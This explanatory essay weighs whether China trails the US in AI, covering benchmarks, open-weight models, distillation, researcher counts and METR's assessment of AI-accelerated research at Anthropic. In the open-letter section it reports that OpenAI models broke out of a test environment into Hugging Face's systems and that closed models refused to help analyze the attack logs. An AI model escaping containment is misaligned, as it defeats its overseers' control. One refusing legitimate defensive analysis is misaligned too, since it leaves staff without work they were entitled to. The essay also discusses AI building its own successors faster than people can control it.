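# Is China falling behind the United States in AI? Researcher counts, open-weight models and how the comparison is measured

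## What is being compared

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are American or Chinese. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that came closer to the best American systems than most observers had expected. Analysts and officials have argued ever since about how far apart the two countries are. Some say China has caught up, citing its share of the world's AI researchers, its papers and patents, and the popularity of the models that Chinese companies give away. Others say the United States still leads by months or more, citing test results and computing power.

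This argument is partly about facts, but probably more about what to count. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted in November 2025 that China would win, two British academics took opposite sides in a joint reply, *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025). Slabaugh, who works on computer vision, answered yes because half of all authors at a leading conference in that field belonged to Chinese institutions, while the United States came second with 17 percent. Starrs answered no because the United States held half of the world's AI computing power and 37 of the 50 most valuable listed AI firms. The two barely contradict each other, and Slabaugh even granted that the United States led in private investment, chip design and large general-purpose models.

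### Building and releasing a model

The models at issue are mostly large language models, which read and write text and computer code. Such a model is a very large mathematical function, and its behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

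Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (roughly three quarters of an English word) in an enormous body of text, and the training program shifts the weights slightly toward values that would have made the prediction better. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the weights are adjusted according to which attempts succeed.

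All this takes people, compute and data. Researchers and engineers choose the design and run the experiments. Compute, the computing power available to train and run models, comes from specialized chips. The US government has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. Data once meant mainly text from the internet, but the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先* that this is changing. For a hard programming task, the final code may be worth less as training material than the full record of how a strong model read the code, found the fault, ran tests and changed its plan after a failure. Training models for such work also takes a great deal of compute, because a model has to attempt the tasks repeatedly in real or simulated software environments.

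One ingredient can partly replace another. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) described how Chinese developers, short of chips, turned to designs that use only a fraction of a model's parameters for each token, and to storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on less hardware. They have also used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This gives a developer some of the benefit of a competitor's compute without owning the chips. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale and without permission. Chan takes the accusation seriously but says that distillation does not fully explain Chinese developers' progress.

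A finished model needs compute again every time somebody uses it, so it matters a good deal who runs it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through an app or a paid interface. Most of the leading American models are closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and alter it. A version that someone has trained further or compressed is called a derivative model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

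Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights later that month so that other organizations could run K3 on their own machines. A model can change from closed to open-weight after its launch. Moonshot first sold K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through a paid interface on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4.

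The frontier is the capability level of the best models at a given date, counting only models the public can use unless otherwise specified. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models.

### Inputs, outputs and adoption

People in this dispute cite three kinds of measures. Inputs are the researchers, chips, electricity and money that go into building AI. Outputs are the papers, patents and models produced, along with the models' test scores. Adoption is how much people use the models, which analysts track through downloads, the number of tokens a service processes, or weekly users.

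A country can lead on one input and still trail on outputs, because training a frontier model requires all the inputs at once, and extra researchers do not make up for a shortage of chips. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. He also notes that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even two measures of what looks like the same input can differ. According to Starrs, China had 46 percent of the world's AI computing clusters in 2025 but only a small fraction as much computing power as the United States, because export controls kept the most advanced chips out of those clusters.

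A country's outputs can be better than its inputs would predict, because efficient methods and distillation get more capability out of each chip. Most comparisons measure output by setting the best American model against the best Chinese one, which leaves out how many companies could have built something nearly as good. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three serious American contenders at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm and a phone maker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models from both countries, also noted the growing depth of China's field in November 2025.

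A country can lead on adoption with weaker models, because users also care about price and being able to run and modify a model themselves. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business site, puts Chinese open models at about 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. It also says that ChatGPT leads by a wide margin among consumers worldwide. Nobody can download ChatGPT, so download counts leave out its users. On revenue, Chan describes American companies as far more successful at earning money directly from the use of their models.

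### Level, trend and forecast

Asking whether China is "falling behind" can mean asking who is ahead today (level), whether the gap is growing or shrinking (trend), or who will lead in some later year (forecast).

Level and trend are easiest to tell apart with invented numbers. Suppose a test has no maximum score. A leading country's best model scores 100 points and has been gaining 6 points a month for some time. A trailing country's best model scores 80 and is gaining 4 points a month.

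| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Follower's lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 136 | 104 | 32 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 172 | 128 | 44 | 7.3 |

The last column gives the capability lag, which is the time between the leader reaching a level and the follower reaching it. The follower improves every month and ends the year with a far better model than the leader had at the start, but it has fallen further behind by both measures of the gap. So neither a list of impressive new Chinese models nor the fact that China is still behind is enough to settle whether China is catching up. A follower that gained 8 points a month would also be behind for most of that year, before drawing level in month 10.

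The gap can shrink when measured in months but grow when measured in points. If a follower is six months behind a leader that gains 5 points a month, the gap is 30 points. If a year later the lag has fallen by a third, to four months, but the leader now gains 10 points a month, the gap has grown by a third, to 40 points. Something like this may have happened. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put Moonshot's model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. Mowshowitz wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now."

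Published claims often confuse whether the gap is shrinking with whether China is behind. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. In both reports the gap was shrinking, but China was still behind. The figures also come from particular tests, where a few percentage points can represent a small or large difference in ability, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are.

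Forecasts depend on assumptions that current scores don't measure, such as how many chips China will be able to buy or make and whether American companies can stop distillation. With pessimistic assumptions about both, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates a possible lag of up to nine months. Qi adds that American companies now use their own models to help develop the next ones, so a lead in capability could become a lead in research speed, and a steady lag could grow. Qi concedes that there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, worries about the opposite outcome, in which the American strategy of focusing on frontier models loses out to cheaper open ones. That forecast is about adoption, so it could come true alongside those of Ahmed and Qi.

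### From DeepSeek-R1 to December 2026

DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Its ability, and how efficiently DeepSeek had trained it, alarmed investors so much that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US history. Specialists had followed DeepSeek for some time, but Stanford HAI notes that its success was unexpected in the wider American debate. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* explains such surprises by noting that neither the governments nor the companies have much incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition is rarely clear until a release reveals it.

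For the next year and a half, U.S. government testers kept finding that Chinese models were improving but still behind. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, the most capable Chinese model released so far, but less capable than the leading American ones. In spring 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though the article acknowledged that new American models could restore some of that lead. Soon afterward, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 fell well short of the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

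In October the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) placed it behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. By early December Kimi had fallen to twelfth with 47 points, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime. But Qi reports that the firm had also revised the index at the end of October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. That is why Kimi could lose eight points without changing. Qi thinks the new tests come closer to what matters in a model. The two rankings alone cannot show how much of Kimi's fall in rank came from new competitors and how much from new questions.

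Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, titled a report on K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI." CAISI's evaluations and Chan's testimony support a different view, that China is close but still months behind. People who hold this second view disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British government estimate that the lag of open models had fallen from 6–10 months in early 2025 to 4–7 months, while Qi sees the United States pulling away again since mid-2026.

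Others reject a single ranking. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers, pushed by their constraints and Beijing's policy, compete along other lines, namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Huxiu compares the two countries' models separately for each use. As of June 2026, it found Chinese models roughly level with American ones in everyday Chinese conversation and in small models that run on a personal computer. It put them one to two years from catching up in long, complex programming work, and two to four years from steady adoption by companies around the world.

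## The case that China is level or ahead

The argument is that China trains the most AI researchers and keeps most of them, and that they produce the most research. Chinese companies use that talent to make the best open-weight models, which developers around the world build on. An American company may still have the best model in any given month, but that matters less if everyone else is building on Chinese models.

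Jensen Huang has argued for nearly every step of this case at one time or another, but he has also said things that don't fit with it, sometimes within the same week.

### From researchers to users

DeepSeek is the usual example of China's homegrown talent. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, cites a Hoover Institution study of the people behind DeepSeek's five main papers. Nearly all of them had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, but most of those returned to China, which Hoover called a "one-way knowledge transfer." The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford University figures that Rogelberg also cites. If Chinese universities can staff a company like DeepSeek almost by themselves, then export controls on chips don't address one of China's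 main strengths. DeepSeek is evidence that home-trained staff can be enough, but because it is a single, unusually successful company, it is weaker evidence that they usually are.

To show that China's AI talent produces research, people mostly cite totals. Cheng (2026), in the China Daily article *Report affirms China's AI rise*, reports that China received about three quarters of the AI patents granted in 2024 and that its AI papers have more citations than those of the United States. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, points to particular inventions instead. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had a model predict continuous vectors (lists of numbers) instead of one token at a time, which made it much more efficient. DeepSeek found a way to compress text into images so that a model could process more of it at lower cost. Nolan adds that Western companies may already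 have been using such methods without publishing them. Any argument based on published research leaves out methods that companies keep secret.

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the top open-weight model in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Such models matter, Huang said in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, because startups, university researchers and scientists need models they can study and change, just as earlier software companies needed the free operating system Linux. If the best models of that kind are Chinese, many people will learn their trade on them. Nolan cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that China had overtaken the United States in downloads of open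 models by late 2025.

The last step, from popularity to lasting advantage, depends on a feedback loop that Huang described in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). A computing platform with many users attracts developers, whose applications make it more useful and bring in more users. He was talking mainly about chips, where Nvidia has benefited from this loop for years, but he expects Chinese engineers to build their own complete set of technologies, from chips to applications, and then export it. His precedent is Huawei, which grew enormous in China's 5G phone market before it sold the equipment abroad.

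### What Huang said, and when

Huang's best-known figure is that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He cited it in Washington on April 30, 2025, according to *NVIDIA CEO* (2025), a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN. The same day he told reporters that China was "not behind" and that "we are very close," according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘not behind’ in AI*. On May 19 he again told Stratechery that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese."

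That same week, Huang worded the claim slightly differently to journalists at a trade show in Taipei, saying that "China is where 50% of the world's AI researchers are," according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). In August he again said that they were "in China," and in December he went back to saying that they "are Chinese." A researcher from Beijing who works in San Francisco fits the "are Chinese" version but not the "in China" one. Huang obviously knows the difference, since he also told Stratechery that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many researchers from China. The argument that China keeps its talent depends on the "in China" version. Huang gave no source for either version in those May conversations.

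Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's forecast changed even faster. In late October 2025 he told a conference in Washington that the United States could lose the race, "but we are well ahead today." On November 5 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race," because American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidized electricity for companies that ran Chinese chips. Later that day he said in a statement that "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital for America to win. The quotations are in Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025).

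The October remark and the forecast can both be right. "Nanoseconds behind" is harder to reconcile with what Huang said at the CSIS event on December 3, when he put the best American models about six months ahead. Asked there whether the United States was really losing, he joked that it had been "a very good headline" and complained that it left out the caveats. He then went through AI layer by layer.

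| Layer | Huang's assessment, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States |
| Chips | The United States is "generations ahead" |
| Infrastructure | A large American data center takes about three years to build; China builds far faster |
| Models | American frontier models are about six months ahead; China is "way ahead on open source" |
| Applications | About 80 percent of Chinese people expect more good than harm from AI and most Americans expect the reverse, so China may put it to use sooner |

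He also said that China had published 70 percent of the previous year's AI patents. This is the most careful version of his position, and it is much weaker than the headline. In this version, China has an advantage in energy and construction, and possibly in applications, but the United States is ahead in chips and in the best models.

### "Effectively closed"

In April 2026, Stanford HAI wrote that the "U.S.-China AI model performance gap has effectively closed." Its evidence came mostly from Arena, where the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March. Stanford did not say that China was ahead. It also warned in the same chapter that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site rather than general ability.

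It also reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to more than 3 percent in March 2026, which complicates the argument about open-weight models. China's highest-scoring model that month was Dola-Seed 2.0, and the top open-weight model, GLM-5, scored ten points lower. The evidence that China had nearly drawn level therefore came from a different model than the evidence that it led in open weights.

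The Chinese press took up the report quickly. Caixin Global (2026), a business outlet, wrote that the gap had "largely closed." Cheng went further in China Daily, writing that the report marked the end of a long-assumed American lead, even though US private investment was 23 times China's. Cheng cited US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as acknowledging the change, but Bessent had said that the American lead might be as narrow as three to six months. Cheng also left out a line from Stanford's summary, quoted by Rogelberg, that the United States is home to the most AI researchers and developers "by far." That line, from the best-known source for near-parity in models, contradicts Huang's claim that half of them are in China, which is the starting point of the argument from talent.

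Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune in March 2026 that the bank had reduced its exposure to American technology and saw China as "the big winner in this tech war." According to Rogelberg, Kumar's reasons were valuation, wider adoption of AI and an advantage in power generation. None of these is a judgment that Chinese models are better. Cheap shares, for example, can be a good investment even in a company that stays behind.

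### Kimi K3 and the open letter

The release of Kimi K3 on July 16 made the argument seem much more urgent. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and below only the two companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag was out of date and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks."

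K3's low price made it more threatening. It cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). American companies such as the coding startup Cursor were already turning to Chinese open models to save money. Their choice is fairly good evidence for the adoption step, because they could have bought any American model. Investors sold shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers, worried that cheap, efficient models would make data center spending harder to justify.

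In a July 21 interview, reported in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, Huang said that "these Chinese models are excellent" and that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. He argued that cheaper AI would lead to more use, which would increase demand for chips. But he no longer seemed to be predicting a Chinese victory, and he put the chance of China running American companies "off the road" at zero.

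The White House considered making companies that used Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for stolen intellectual property. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an American model. If much of K3's ability came from distillation, it is weaker evidence of what Chinese researchers can do on their own, but it is just as useful to the people who download it.

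Beijing was also presenting itself as the champion of openness. The day after K3's release, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology should be "a symphony of global cooperation," and offered 5,000 training places to developing countries. Lichtenberg also reports that 29 countries had just agreed to set up an AI cooperation body based in Shanghai.

Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on July 24. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signers, including OpenAI. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Google joined over the weekend and the letter had 235 signers by August 2.

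The signers argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, strengthen competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after publication and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure." That month, for example, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help, so its staff used open models instead, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. The signers also defended distillation as a common technique and asked for narrow legal remedies where companies used it unlawfully.

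The letter's signers believe leadership depends on an open ecosystem that spreads through the whole economy, rather than on "one frontier AI model," and they concluded that the United States should build that ecosystem. The idea that leadership depends on such an ecosystem is also part of the case for China. But the letter does not mention China or rank the two countries' models. It supports the claim that open models matter, but it is not an admission by American industry that China has won.

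Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later, warning about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. Willison notes that Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### What the claimants stand to gain

In spring 2025 the US government blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion and gave up $15 billion in sales, in a market worth about $50 billion a year. When he told the journalists in Taipei that half of all AI researchers were in China, he was explaining why Nvidia needed to sell there. That July he told Chinese state television that China's AI would advance even without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs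 (2025). Both claims support the conclusion that export controls hurt Nvidia without stopping China.

Huang's interest in selling chips is a reason to check his claims, but not to think them false. The number of researchers in China does not depend on who cites it. American companies that warn about Chinese models have interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public that summer. Stanford and Fedasiuk, who don't sell chips, also concluded that the gap in models had nearly closed. Huang's interest is probably more useful for explaining his choice of words. He gains if Washington worries enough about China to loosen the rules on chips, but not so much that it bans Chinese models, so "nanoseconds behind" is about what one would expect him to say.

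### What has to be true

The claim that China is level today needs only one thing, which is that its best models are about as good as America's. It could be true even if every figure about researchers and patents were wrong. The larger claim, that China is ahead or will be because of its talent and its open models, needs all of the following:

1. About half of the leading AI researchers work in China, rather than merely coming from there, and most of those who study abroad return.
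2. China's large share of papers and patents reflects research that makes models better.
3. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by weeks or a few months at most.
4. Chinese companies can keep up that pace with the chips they are able to get, and without relying on the outputs of American models.
5. Developers outside China build on these models on a scale that matters next to the use of closed American services.
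6. That use brings China a lasting advantage, even when an American company downloads the weights for free and runs them on Nvidia chips in its own data center.

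## The case that the United States is ahead and staying ahead

People who think the United States leads are talking about the most capable models, so they can accept most of what the other side says about researchers and downloads. American companies have consistently built the best models, and they have far more compute for training the next ones. They also keep their strongest models closed, so rankings of open-weight models, where China does best, leave those models out. Because they now use their models to help build the next ones, a lead of several months could grow on its own.

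### An American frontier

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The results were more moderate than his statement. The best American model won on almost every benchmark, but even in software engineering and hacking, where the gap was largest, it solved only a little over 20 percent more tasks.

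Anthropic's estimate is similar to Epoch's. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, told a conference in Aspen on July 15, 2026, the day before Kimi K3 came out, that the American lead averaged six to nine months. He thought the lead would have been a year to 18 months without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

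K3 was the hardest test of this view. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated from partial results that K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index. The two countries' projected trend lines never met on that index, but they met in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index. The analyst trusted Epoch's index more and thought K3 looked so good partly because American companies were holding back their best models, for fear of legal trouble over hacking and weapons-related abilities. The analyst predicted that nobody would talk of China catching up once those models came out. This was only partly right, since stronger American models did follow, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still came close to the top of the Artificial Analysis index in October.

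### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The claim that the lead will last depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, and that they interviewed about fifteen employees.

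METR says Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for internal models, figures on the compute used in each kind of training, analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

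METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR's main yardstick was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny gives the estimates:

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
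| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. For comparing countries, 1.4 is arguably the better starting point, since Anthropic is only one of the American companies at the frontier.

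The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. That explanation doesn't hold once the internal models are included.

Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration in AI development. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life." METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent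 further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can see the benchmark trend, but they cannot check what caused it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are also missing, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Mowshowitz takes METR to be hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, which may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

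Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

Anthropic seems to have understated its progress in public, even though it was about to sell shares and might have gained by exaggerating. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic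 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From one company to a national lead

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers, because a model's capability depends on training compute as well as better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. That range assumes compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier progress. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

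Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of the work done. To make progress 2 to 3 times faster, the work must then go 4 to 9 times faster. Cotra settles on roughly 10 times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Kwa (2026), also of METR, reached a much looser bound. Kwa infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, because Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

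In Cotra's model, an AI assistant that makes researchers ten times as productive speeds up every laboratory by the same factor, however few chips the laboratory has for experiments. The American lead grows only if American researchers have better assistants than Chinese researchers do, or more compute to run them on. Both are plausible, because American companies can use their unreleased models internally, and running thousands of copies of a model takes many chips.

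How much the lead grows depends on how much Chinese developers also speed up. Suppose a follower is seven months behind a leader moving at the same pace, and the leader then doubles its pace. In the table, one unit is the progress either side made in a month before the leader sped up.

| Follower's new pace | Gap after a year, in units | Capability lag, in months | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
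|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 13 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the follower's progress speeds up by 50%, the gap in capability nearly doubles while the lag in months shrinks slightly. CAISI and Epoch report the lag in months, so their estimates could miss a fast-growing national lead in capability.

Faster research at Anthropic might not widen the American lead, partly because Chinese developers have capable assistants too. According to scaling01, K3 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips. Researchers who can write kernels quickly can test new ideas sooner. K3's weights are public, so other Chinese laboratories can also use it.

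Knowledge also spreads. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If a few paragraphs in a public report could do that, so could a leak or an employee who changes jobs. The redactions also partly support the American case, since they show that Anthropic has valuable knowledge and is protecting it.

Copying the models is probably the more serious problem. If Chhabra's figures are right, distillation has already erased about half of the United States' lead, and a model that AI helped to build is as easy to copy as any other once it is on sale. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories in October 2026 to make it harder to extract its models' reasoning. Even without copying, followers can learn from the frontier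 which directions work.

American companies might also slow down on purpose. In a September 12 essay, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Chan and Huamani report that he was concerned that AI that builds its own successors could advance faster than people's ability to control it. If American companies took his advice and Chinese companies did not, the United States would not use all of its advantage in research speed.

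### The interests behind the claims

CAISI's methods are better than its political role might suggest. It is a U.S. government agency that evaluates a foreign competitor's products. NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI," and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. But for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. And it reported a finding that doesn't support the case for American dominance, that V4 was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

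What CAISI is allowed to publish may be a bigger problem. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked about press reports that the White House had forced out two of the agency's leaders and blocked it from publishing model assessments. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If officials choose which evaluations to publish, the public record can be misleading even when every published result is sound.

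Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since free Chinese models compete with its own. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in late July Amodei called for policies to slow China's AI development and for mandatory safety testing of all models before release. Open-weight developers would probably find such tests harder to pass because, as Amodei also wrote, guardrails are difficult to apply to their models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups warned that an outright ban on Chinese open-weight models would give the market to Anthropic. Amodei denies ever asking for such a ban.

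Chhabra's estimate also suits a company that wants tighter export controls, since a lead of six to nine months is worth defending but could be lost. But the estimate is close to the figures from Epoch and CAISI, so there is little reason to think Chhabra invented it. Commercial interests also don't fully determine what American companies say, since OpenAI signed the July letter supporting open weights.

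### What the case depends on

The United States is ahead today if it has the best models, but the claim that it will stay ahead also depends on the other premises in this table.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The best models are American, even on tests that developers could not prepare for | A Chinese model that leads on held-out benchmarks |
| Companies' unreleased models add to the American lead | Evidence that Chinese companies hold back equally strong ones |
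| AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and other American companies are accelerating too | A return to the old pace at Anthropic, or no change of pace at OpenAI and Google |
| Chinese developers gain less from AI-assisted research | A similar acceleration inside a Chinese company |
| Methods and model outputs reach competitors slowly | Chinese models that match new American abilities within weeks |
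| The United States keeps its advantage in compute and goes on using it | Large-scale Chinese production of comparable chips, or a slowdown that only American companies observe |

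## Counting AI researchers

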